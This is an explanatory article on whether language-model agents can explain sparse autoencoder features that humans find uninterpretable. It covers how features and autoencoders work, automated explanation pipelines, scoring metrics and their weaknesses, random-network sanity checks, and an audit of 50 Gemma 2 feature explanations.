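# Can LLM agents explain neural network features that human researchers cannot interpret?

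## What a feature is, and what it means for one to resist interpretation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns input into output, by working out what parts of its computation respond to and what they do. In large language models, many researchers study features. A feature here is one unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that splits the model's internal activity into many thousands of such units. Some features are easy to interpret. One in Google's Gemma 2 model responds to mentions of density, another to the word "dashboard". Others look meaningless to the people who inspect them, and if enough of them are beyond human understanding, there is a limit to how well anyone can understand these models. Since late 2025, several groups have given language models the tools to run their own experiments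 on such features, in the hope that these agents will find explanations where people found none at first look. Whether they succeed depends partly on what "cannot interpret" means, which can be at least three different things.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it has a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each layer computes new lists from the previous ones, and the last layer produces a score for every token that might come next. The obvious way to study activations is to take one number in the list, called a neuron, and see which texts make it large.

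That mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page) and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

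The usual explanation is a hypothesis called superposition. Text contains far more things worth tracking than a model has neurons, but most of them are absent from any given sentence. A network can therefore give each one its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons, and tolerate some overlap, since two overlapping directions are seldom in use together. Bricken and colleagues add that training can favour mixed neurons even without this pressure. Their example is a network with a single on/off neuron and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token correctly but otherwise has to divide its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always divides its probability between two tokens, for a lower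 average loss of ln 2, or about 0.7.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to undo the mixing. Researchers train it to reproduce the language model's activations at one place in the model, with the restriction that only a few of its units may be active at a time. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe an encoder and a decoder, which can be written as

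$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(E\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{c}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of $n$ activations for one token. The encoder turns it into a much longer list $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder uses that list to compute $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$. The SAE learns the matrices $E$ and $D$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. In the simplest version, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

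Each of the $M$ entries is one feature, and its value $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's strength on that token. Each feature also has a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the $i$-th column of $D$. The reconstruction is an offset plus a weighted sum of these directions, $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$. We can therefore ask on which text a feature's strength is above zero and, separately, how its direction affects the model's output when the feature is active.

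Training minimises a loss with two terms, which Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give in its classic form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, equal to the sum of all feature strengths weighted by $\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ means fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Gemma Scope uses a variant whose penalty counts the active features regardless of strength. Its activation function, JumpReLU, sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which is learned separately for each feature during training.

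These dictionaries of features are large. Bricken and colleagues worked mostly with 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons, and went up to 131,072. Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released for anyone to use, covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Its SAEs have about 16,000 features per layer at the small end and 131,000 per layer in the wider set for the 9-billion-parameter model, with a few of about a million. In all it holds more than 30 million features, although many probably overlap. It remains a standard testbed: Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, set their AI agents to search one of its 131,072-feature dictionaries. (Lieberum and colleagues call the units "latents", to keep the word "feature" free for whatever concepts the model itself holds. Other papers use the words interchangeably.)

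An SAE's training loss does not reward features for being understandable to people. Researchers hope that a model stores its concepts as directions, that only a few are active at once, and that an SAE will therefore find them because it also represents activations using a few directions at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who uses an SAE has already accepted this theory, even though the method appears to rely only on the data.

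The features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds tend to be easier to interpret than neurons. Bricken and colleagues had one team member rate neurons and features blind, across the whole range of activation strengths. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Only one person rated the 162 neurons and features, but the gap is wide. The team also trained an SAE on a copy of the model whose weights they had randomly shuffled. This SAE still produced features. Many responded to a single token, while others fired on arbitrary-looking selections of LaTeX or code that the researchers could not interpret. An SAE returns features even when there is little to find, so a baffling feature in a real model could be a by-product of the method.

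### What a researcher sees

Most people encounter features on Neuronpedia, an open-source website where visitors can search more than 50 million of them. According to its *SAE Features* guide, each feature's page shows its top-activating examples, which are the passages from a text sample on which the feature is strongest. The page also lists the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses, gives one or more short explanations written by a language model, and has a box where visitors can type their own text to see how strongly the feature responds. Multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights gives a rough estimate of how much the feature raises or lowers the score of each possible next token, and the token lists are based on these estimates.

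Three real pages give an idea of the range.

| | Feature 20156 | Feature 6548 | Feature 2878 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | Gemma 2 9B (chat version), layer 9 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 |
| Features in the SAE | 131,072 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Automatic explanations | "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code"; "dashboard" | "references to density in various contexts"; "density"; "density of things" | "sequences of code or structured formatting elements"; "Tokens preceding numbers and abbreviations"; "numbers and separators" |
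| Some promoted tokens | Dashboard (2.17), dashboards (1.60), DASH (1.23) | densities (0.84), packs (0.83), Denny (0.82) | and (1.09), to (1.07), for (1.07), has (1.05) |
| Active on | 0.003% of tokens | 0.384% of tokens | 2.132% of tokens |

The dashboard feature on Neuronpedia is about as clear as features get, because its explanations and promoted tokens all point to one word. The explanations for the density feature also agree, though its promoted tokens include "packs" and "Denny". Feature 2878 is less clear. The three explanations on its Neuronpedia page describe different things, nobody has scored any of them, and the promoted tokens are among the most common words in English.

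The percentages in the last row affect how much of a feature's activity a person can read. The sample behind the page for feature 2878 has 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens, and the feature is active on roughly 100,000 of them. Someone who reads the ten strongest passages has seen only a small and unusual part of what it does. The dashboard feature is active on fewer than a hundred tokens in its sample, so a patient reader could go through every one.

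### The single-pass explanation

There are too many such pages, 30 million, for people to read, so language models write the explanations. The method dates to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly on OpenAI's scale. A little over 1,000, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more.

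The research group EleutherAI then adapted the idea to SAE features in an open-source library, Delphi, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe. It goes like this:

1. Run the language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text, in stretches of 256, and record where each feature is active and how strongly.
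2. For each feature, sample 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active.
3. Show these to another language model (Llama 3.1 70B, in their case), with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed after each passage, and ask for a concise description of what they have in common.

Another model call then scores the description. Writing explanations costs about $200 per million features, which is the method's main attraction.

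The choice of passages in the second step strongly affects the result. Paulo and colleagues found that if the explainer sees only the strongest examples, it tends to write a precise description that fits them but misses the weaker activations. If it sees examples from every level of strength, the description may be too broad to mean much. Rare features are a separate problem. In one Gemma 2 SAE with 131,000 features, 30% were active fewer than 200 times in the whole sample, and 15% were never active.

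Neuronpedia's explainers are similar. One is OpenAI's 2023 method with some changes by Lin, which Neuronpedia modified in May 2025 to show the explainer the promoted tokens as well. Another gives the explainer 24 tokens around each peak and the ten most promoted tokens. In all of these versions, the explainer gets a fixed set of evidence and writes one answer. It cannot write a sentence about a door to test whether a feature responds to the word "lock" only in computer code.

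### Three things that "uninterpretable" can mean

Sometimes "uninterpretable" means only that nobody saw a pattern. A recent Neuronpedia listing gives an example from a close relative of an SAE trained on the model Gemma 3. The feature activated most strongly on the tokens "Lookout", "alan", "something", "locked", "time" and "DIAG". The explainer produced several hundred rambling words about these tokens without settling on a pattern, and the site published that text as the explanation.

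Failing to see a pattern at first is weak evidence that none exists. Bricken and colleagues found three features that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. One responded mainly to the letters and one to the digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded especially to the token "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces in base64. The feature was responding to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. People wouldn't spot this by eye because they don't read base64, but they can understand it once told.

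In other cases, people or a language model propose a pattern, but it fails to predict when the feature is active. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated each of GPT-4's explanations as a claim that a neuron is active on all texts about some concept and on no others. They found high error rates even among the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident. A small change in wording can sometimes fix an explanation. *Not all features are created equal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a feature that is active on the slash in "coffee/tea" and on no other slash. One automatic method explained the feature as "or", and a scoring model given that explanation predicted its activity slightly worse than chance. Given "coffee or tea" instead, the scoring model was right 90% of the time. An explanation can also fail because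 it describes the text that activates a feature and not the feature's effect on the model's output. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that pushes the model towards words about reputation, but no simple pattern in the text that activates it.

The third possibility is that a correct description exists but people could not grasp it. OpenAI raised this in 2023, when it suggested that some neurons might represent concepts that humans "don't understand or have words for". Those are two different conditions, because people can easily understand some concepts that have no word, such as the slash between "coffee" and "tea".

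Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish more carefully between concepts that humans lack and concepts that they cannot learn. Let $C_M$ be the concepts a machine uses and $C_H$ the concepts a human has. The difference $C_M \setminus C_H$ contains the concepts only the machine has, but the human may be able to learn many of them with effort or a good enough explanation. Only those the human still cannot learn count as alien. The human may take their time and use notes and other aids, so a long description does not by itself make a feature alien. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, without arguing for it, that most of what matters in a model's behaviour is understandable in this sense, and they call this the weak Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

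These meanings are easy to confuse. The LessWrong post's main example of an "obscure" feature is active on passages about African history, database manuals, Python code and tourist guides to Venice. Two automatic explanations of it scored near chance. The post calls such features nonsensical, but later suggests that they might hold concepts for which people have no vocabulary. The top examples have nothing visible in common, which fits both ideas. It also fits a third possibility, that the feature follows a simple rule that nobody has tested for. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, Maher and colleagues (2026) suspect that many features reputed to be uninterpretable follow such rules.

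Better experiments can reveal patterns that people missed and correct wrong explanations, but they don't help people understand a description that is beyond them. If an agent explains a feature that had baffled researchers, and they can then use the explanation to predict the feature, it was within human reach. If the agent fails, the feature might be an alien concept, but it could equally be a by-product of the SAE's training or a simple rule that the agent's tests missed. Good evidence for an alien concept would require a description that demonstrably predicts the feature but that people still cannot apply after a serious effort. The usual scores aren't designed to detect this, because a language model applies the explanation instead of a person.

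## How explanations are scored

An explanation should let someone predict where the feature is active, so researchers can score it by checking the predictions against the recorded activations. Usually a language model, called the judge, makes the predictions. Scoring methods differ in which texts they use and how exact the predictions must be, so the same explanation can do well on one and fail another.

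### Predicting activity on existing text

The oldest of these scores is simulation, from OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2. The judge gets the explanation and a passage, and predicts the feature's strength on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted strengths $\hat{a}_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

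A perfect simulation scores 1, and one unrelated to the real activation strengths scores about 0. The usual test set mixes the passages that activate the feature most strongly with random ones, which gives the strongest passages far more weight than they have in ordinary text. The score also depends on predicting exactly where the feature is active. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, the explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored only 0.19 because the judge had to work out which parts of each URL the feature was active on.

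Paulo and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no prediction captures most of what matters, since an SAE feature is zero almost everywhere. In detection, the judge gets the explanation and a few passages at a time, and decides for each passage whether the feature is active anywhere in it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the formula for the version in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs:

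$$\text{detection score} = \frac{\text{number of passages where } \hat{y}_m = y_m}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of passages in the test, $y_m$ is 1 if the feature is active in passage $m$ and 0 if not, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's answer. The score is the fraction of correct answers. Test sets often contain equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, so guessing scores about 0.5. In one set of experiments on a Gemma 2 SAE, Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.74, compared with 0.51 for random explanations.

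An accuracy score doesn't show what kind of mistakes an explanation leads to. For example, on a test set of 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages, a broad explanation and a narrow one could have the same accuracy but lead to different mistakes.

| | Broad explanation | Narrow explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages caught | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Non-activating passages wrongly flagged | 20 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
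| Detection score | (45 + 30) / 100 = 75% | (25 + 50) / 100 = 75% |
| Passages flagged in 10,000 ordinary ones, if 100 activate the feature | 90 rightly, 3,960 wrongly | 50 rightly, 0 wrongly |

The two explanations get the same score, but on ordinary text, where activating passages are rare, nearly every passage the broad one flags would be a false positive. The narrow one would produce no false positives but would miss half of the feature's activity. Reporting the false positive and false negative rates separately would show this difference.

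Random non-activating passages also make detection too easy because they rarely reveal when an explanation is too broad. For example, a feature might respond to the word "lock" only in computer code, while its explanation just says "the word 'lock'". Hardly any random passages contain the word, so the judge would almost never wrongly predict that the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking counterexamples from features with similar directions, which tend to be active on similar text. They cite earlier work in which many explanations could not distinguish between such features.

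Fuzzing applies the same test to tokens. The judge sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the feature would be active on those tokens. The URL explanation scored 0.97, since the judge only had to recognise a highlighted piece of a URL, not choose the piece itself. Fuzzing is a weaker test of whether an explanation gets the context right. The explanation of another of Paulo and colleagues' features described verbs that "link a subject to additional information", typically in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognise the right verbs once they were highlighted, but such verbs are very common, so the explanation did not help it find the passages in which the feature was active. Detection has the opposite weakness, because an explanation can describe the right sort of passage and be wrong about the token.

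The embedding score does without a large judge. A small model converts the explanation and every passage into vectors, $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{e}$, and ranks the passages by their similarity to the explanation,

$$\cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{e}) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{e}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{e}\|}.$$

The score is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one. Random ranking would score 0.5. The embedding score takes very little compute, but it mostly reflects what a passage is about. One feature was active on words such as "plus", and its explanation mentioned logical operators and conjunctions. The explanation scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on the embedding score, because a sentence about potato bread that begins with "Plus" isn't similar in meaning to a description of conjunctions.

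Paulo and colleagues also tried a surprisal score, which measures how much the explanation $z$ helps a language model predict the passage $x$ itself. For each passage, they computed $\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$, where $\tilde{z}$ is the dummy explanation "Various unrelated sentences". They calculated the AUROC as before. They compared all five scores with each other on 800 explanations, and with people's ratings on 81 explanations.

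| Score | Rank correlation with simulation | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1 | 0.60 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 | $676 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 | $588 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 | about $50 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 | not reported |

The human raters chose from four options, ranging from "not related to the text" to a description of "the activation of the tokens". The top option is close to what fuzzing tests, which may partly explain why fuzzing ranked first. At 0.69, there can still be considerable disagreement about individual features. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

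### Testing an explanation on new text

All of these scores rely on existing text. In SAGE, Han and colleagues use generative accuracy, which relies on newly written text instead. A language model writes texts that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, and the researchers run them through the model under study and count how many activate the feature.

An explanation that is too narrow can get full marks on this test. If a feature responds to the names of all twelve months and the explanation says "January", every text about January will activate it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, therefore add a test of the explanation's limits. Their language model writes a set $P$ of texts that should activate feature $i$ and a set $B$ of texts that are close in meaning but fall outside the explanation, and so should not. With $f_i(x)$ for the feature's strength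 on text $x$ and $\tau$ for a threshold, the two scores are

$$\text{Act} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x) > \tau], \qquad \text{Bnd} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x) \le \tau].$$

Activation coverage (Act) is the generative accuracy, which measures how often texts that fit the explanation activate the feature. Boundary rejection (Bnd) measures how often texts just outside the explanation fail to activate it. Suppose a feature activates on texts about January or February, but not on a text about Tuesday at noon. The explanation "January" would score poorly on Bnd because it leaves out February, and "dates and times" would score poorly on Act because it includes Tuesday at noon.

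Liu and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, $2 \cdot \text{Act} \cdot \text{Bnd} / (\text{Act} + \text{Bnd})$, which stays low if either is low. An explanation with activation coverage of 0.9 and boundary rejection of 0.5 gets

$$\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 + 0.5} = \frac{0.9}{1.4} \approx 0.64,$$

where an ordinary average would give 0.70. It would also fail their stricter criterion, which requires at least 0.8 on each.

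Boundary rejection addresses the "lock" problem directly if the model writes about door locks. If it writes about an unrelated topic, such as bananas, almost any explanation will pass. The score therefore depends on how well the test writer guesses where an explanation is likely to be wrong, so two groups that report boundary rejection may have used tests of very different difficulty.

Sometimes generative accuracy is low because of the feature rather than the explanation. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for this by leaving the explanation out. A language model is given passages that activate a feature and writes ten similar ones, and the feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. Some features with clear top-activating examples have low sensitivity, meaning that many texts very similar to those examples don't activate them. No short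 explanation of such a feature is likely to score well on generative accuracy. In preliminary experiments, giving the model an automatic explanation along with the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which is some evidence against the quality of the explanations.

### Finding the intruder

With most scores, a low result could mean a bad explanation or a feature with no simple pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted a test called intruder detection that avoids the problem, since it needs no explanation:

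1. Pick a feature, and one tenth of its activations when ranked by strength.
2. Take four short passages from that tenth, with the active tokens highlighted.
3. Add an intruder, a passage that activates other features but not this one, with a similar number of tokens highlighted at random.
4. Ask a person or a language model which of the five is the intruder.

The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over all ten levels of strength. Guessing gives 20%, and people do much better. Accuracy is up to 20% higher for a feature's strongest passages than for its weakest.

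Paulo and Belrose also tried a variant in which all five passages activate the feature, but one activates it at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a very weakly activating passage among four very strongly activating ones 51% of the time. If features switched on for one concept and off for everything else, strong and weak passages would look alike, and the model would be right close to 20% of the time, by chance. The difference between strong and weak passages may be why explanations written from the strongest ones tend to miss the weaker ones.

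Intruder detection tests whether a feature's examples share a visible pattern, but it doesn't identify the pattern. A feature can therefore pass without being understood. The base64 feature that puzzled Bricken and colleagues would probably pass, because anyone can see that an English sentence doesn't belong with four base64 strings, even without knowing that the feature prefers base64 that encodes ordinary text. A feature that follows a rule can also fail, because a rule that depends on something 200 tokens earlier would be invisible in 32-token passages. A low score is evidence that nobody saw a pattern in short passages, which is the weakest meaning of "uninterpretable".

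### What a language model judge favours

Short, broad descriptions have an advantage with these judges because they are easy to apply. A careful explanation with several conditions may be more accurate, but the judge has to check every condition against every passage and can make mistakes. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's *automating interpretability with agents 2*, "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while a fuller description that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. If both parts of the fuller description are true, it is unlikely to be a worse account of the feature, so the judge probably applied it badly.

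The judge's instructions can also affect the score. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new way to train SAEs, includes its full prompts. They limit explanations to 30 words and tell the judge not to be "overly specific" when it interprets the result. By contrast, the prompt for rating features in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tells the judge to be conservative about vague explanations, such as "things" or "context words", and about broad comma-separated lists. Scores from judges with such different instructions aren't comparable, even if both are called interpretability scores.

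A judge may also give higher scores to explanations phrased the way it would phrase them itself. Parkhamchuk and Payne used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write all the automatic explanations and to judge them. As they revised their agent's instructions, its explanations drifted towards the style that scored well. This may have happened because the model scored its own style more highly, or because optimising against any fixed score has this effect, and their experiment can't separate the two. Liu and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, repeat some of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgements without access to the original scores. The two models agreed on 87.1% of pass-or-fail decisions about what features do to the output, and on 80.4% of those about how a feature's inputs and outputs are connected.

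Agreement between judges and people looks better, at least on easy features. Jin and colleagues asked three annotators to read activating passages for each of 30 features, summarize the pattern, and predict whether the feature would be active on 15 new passages. GPT-5-mini, the study's judge, made the same prediction as the annotators 97.3% of the time. The correlation between the model's and the annotators' feature scores was lower, averaging 0.74 and ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

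These two numbers are consistent if most of the features were easy. Average scores for most of the SAEs in the paper were around 0.92, so features differed by only a few predictions, and a few disagreements were enough to change their ranking. The study is good evidence that GPT-5-mini can substitute for people on typical features, but much weaker evidence for difficult ones, because a random sample of 30 would contain few of them. Results for the intruder test are similar. Paulo and Belrose found a rank correlation of 0.85 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people on 56 features, although features tended to score as less interpretable when the model took the test than when people did.

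### High scores on a random network

If high scores showed that features were part of what a model had learned, features from a model that had learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the activations of the normal models and of several random versions. One version was the network before any training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) or leaving those unchanged. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and scored explanations for 100 features from each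 SAE.

The fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks were often similar, particularly in the larger models, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

The reason seems to be that a random network still treats the same word in the same way each time. Its activations for "papers" differ from those for "tasks", so an SAE can find a feature for each, and Heap and colleagues list examples of exactly this kind. A feature that is active on one word is very easy to explain and to score. To measure it, they computed the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens,

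$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. $H$ is zero for a feature that is active on only one token, and grows as the activity spreads over more of them. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it stayed low. Only the trained models had features that were spread over many tokens and still had explanations that scored well, which is roughly what one would hope to find in a model that has learned something about language.

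A high score shows that a feature follows a predictable pattern, but not that the model uses that pattern. The explanation can still be correct, even in a random network, where a feature said to respond to "papers" may do exactly that. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. But a good average score isn't enough to conclude that an SAE has found the concepts a model works with. To learn whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see what happens to the output.

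In a follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. On detection, with 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages per feature, their partly random SAEs scored 0.87 and normal ones 0.90. But the 0.87 comes from the least constrained version, in which each feature's direction starts out random and training can turn it by up to about 37 degrees. When they fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained just the decoder and each feature's activation threshold, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Paulo and colleagues had already found that an untrained SAE scores barely above chance, with a median of 0.54 on detection. The scores can therefore be used to tell whether an SAE has been fitted to the activations, but they are poor evidence that it has found the model's own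 concepts.

Newer measures compare features with existing human labels. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) does this for SAEs trained on image models, using photographs in which people have marked what is present. Its best measure, TAPAScore, falls almost to zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations. Those are easier cases than the one Heap and colleagues raised, in which the SAE is properly trained but the network is random.

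## What a single pass over examples misses

Many explanations are wrong because the examples they were based on were not enough to determine what the feature responds to. In a single pass, a person or a language model usually sees only passages in which the feature is active, and often only those in which it is most active. These passages can't show that an explanation is too broad, because an overly broad explanation still fits all of them. If the feature is strongly active in every passage, they may also fail to show that an explanation is too narrow, because the feature may be only weakly active in the cases it leaves out.

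### Several explanations fit the same examples

According to one automatic explanation, a feature responded to third-person singular verbs. *SAEExplainer* (2026), a paper on training a language model to write explanations, reports that texts generated from this description did not activate the feature, and that the real trigger is the word "Hates" in film titles. The mistake is easy to understand. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the broader description fits every such title. Three possible explanations make these predictions:

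| Passage | Third-person singular verbs | The word "hates" | "Hates" in film titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A film title containing "Hates" | active | active | active |
| "My sister hates onions" | active | active | inactive |
| "My sister walks to work" | active | inactive | inactive |

A near miss would help a reader choose between these explanations. This is a passage that closely resembles the activating ones but does not activate the feature. A list of top-activating examples never contains near misses, so adding a hundred more film titles to it would not help.

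The paper's other example is a feature that Neuronpedia explained as instructions for web development. The feature responds to code in one programming language, Dart, so texts written from that explanation did not activate it at all. Both examples were chosen to show the paper's method at its best, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by comparing a feature's activity on step-by-step reasoning with its activity on other text. But reasoning text also contains many words like "Wait" and "Let", so a feature that only detects those words would look like a reasoning feature too. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the team took the 100 features with the largest difference in activity. They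 then inserted a few of the tokens that activate each feature most strongly into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, depending on the combination.

For the remaining features the team analysed, a language model wrote targeted counterexamples. Some imitated the style of reasoning without the substance, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that began with "Okay, the biggest issue". Others paraphrased real reasoning and no longer activated the feature. None of the features met the team's definition of a genuine reasoning feature. That definition is strict, since it requires a feature to ignore wording altogether, but the failures show how misleading the original comparison was.

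Ma, Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect simple triggers. In their simplified model, the activations on reasoning text are $a\mathbf{v}_1 + b\mathbf{g}$. The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ stands for a cue that is always present, such as the word "wait", and $\mathbf{g}$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread over $k-1$ other directions. With a sparsity penalty $\lambda$, the share of the varying part that survives is on average at most

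$$\Psi(u) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

When $u = 1$, the limit is about 48%. Spreading the same variation over four times as many directions doubles $u$ and lowers the limit to about 5%. The cue needs only one direction, so it is much easier to keep. Real SAE training is messier, but the result fits Maher and colleagues' suspicion that many puzzling features follow simple rules.

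Better explainers don't seem to produce much better explanations from the same kind of evidence. Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.74 for explanations by Llama 3.1 70B, 0.75 for those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.74 for those a person wrote for 100 features. Showing the explainer 40 examples instead of 10 raised the score from 0.71 to 0.74, but with 60 it was 0.73. Asking the model to reason step by step made no real difference. The judge's own limits may account for some of this plateau, but we would also expect a plateau if the examples limited how good the explanations could be.

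### The strongest passages are unusual

The examples that activate a feature most strongly often look tidier than the rest. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that a feature's weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total, look different and much noisier.

One feature that Paulo and colleagues examined shows how this can produce a misleading explanation. Given only the passages that activated the feature most strongly, the explainer described it as being about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, such as physical barriers, chemicals or computer memory. A sample from all levels of activation also contained "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. An explanation that included these scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the one about buffers. Much of the feature's activity seems to depend on the spelling, although the concept of a buffer was a sensible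 reading of the top examples.

This kind of error is easy to miss when the test passages also come from the top of the list. The narrow explanation then scores well because the test leaves out the activity it fails to predict. Paulo and colleagues avoided this by drawing ten test passages from each tenth of the feature's range. Explanations based on the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive passages, but their accuracy fell faster as the activations weakened.

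Researchers still use the strongest examples because they are easy to collect. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how choices like these affect interpretability scores, gives its explainer the ten sentences that activate each feature most strongly and calls this the standard number. Its detection test uses ten random inactive sentences, which are unlikely to include one that closely resembles the active sentences.

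### An audit of 50 features

To see how often a single pass goes wrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's explanations of the first 50 features in an SAE with about 16,000 features, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared each explanation with one written by a person.

An explanation had to account for most of a feature's activations in one or two short sentences, with clear boundaries. It also had to hold for edge cases and weak activations, and mention any clear effect the feature had on the model's output. Missing any of these criteria counted as failure, and 19 of the 50 explanations failed.

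| Type of failure | Explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | not given here |
| Missed that the feature is output-centric (better described by the tokens it promotes) | 7 | Feature 11 anticipates words related to applications, but Delphi described the preceding text |
| Factually wrong | 2 | Feature 36 responds to tokens ending in "u", but Delphi described "short substrings" |
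| Unclear or too long | 3 | Feature 44 took 89 words, where the human version took 14 |

Feature 36 is a small example of the same problem as "Hates". A token ending in "u" may well be a short substring, so Delphi's explanation is true of the examples but almost useless for predicting new ones. The pattern is obvious to a person who knows to look at the last letter. It is harder for language models to detect, since they process each token as a single unit, without direct access to its spelling. A few short tokens with other endings would have ruled out Delphi's explanation.

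Parkhamchuk and Payne mention another factual error, in which Delphi attributed a feature's activity to the preposition "on" when the feature was responding to nouns related to television. Presumably the two often appeared together in phrases like "on television", so the examples alone would have given the explainer little reason to prefer one over the other.

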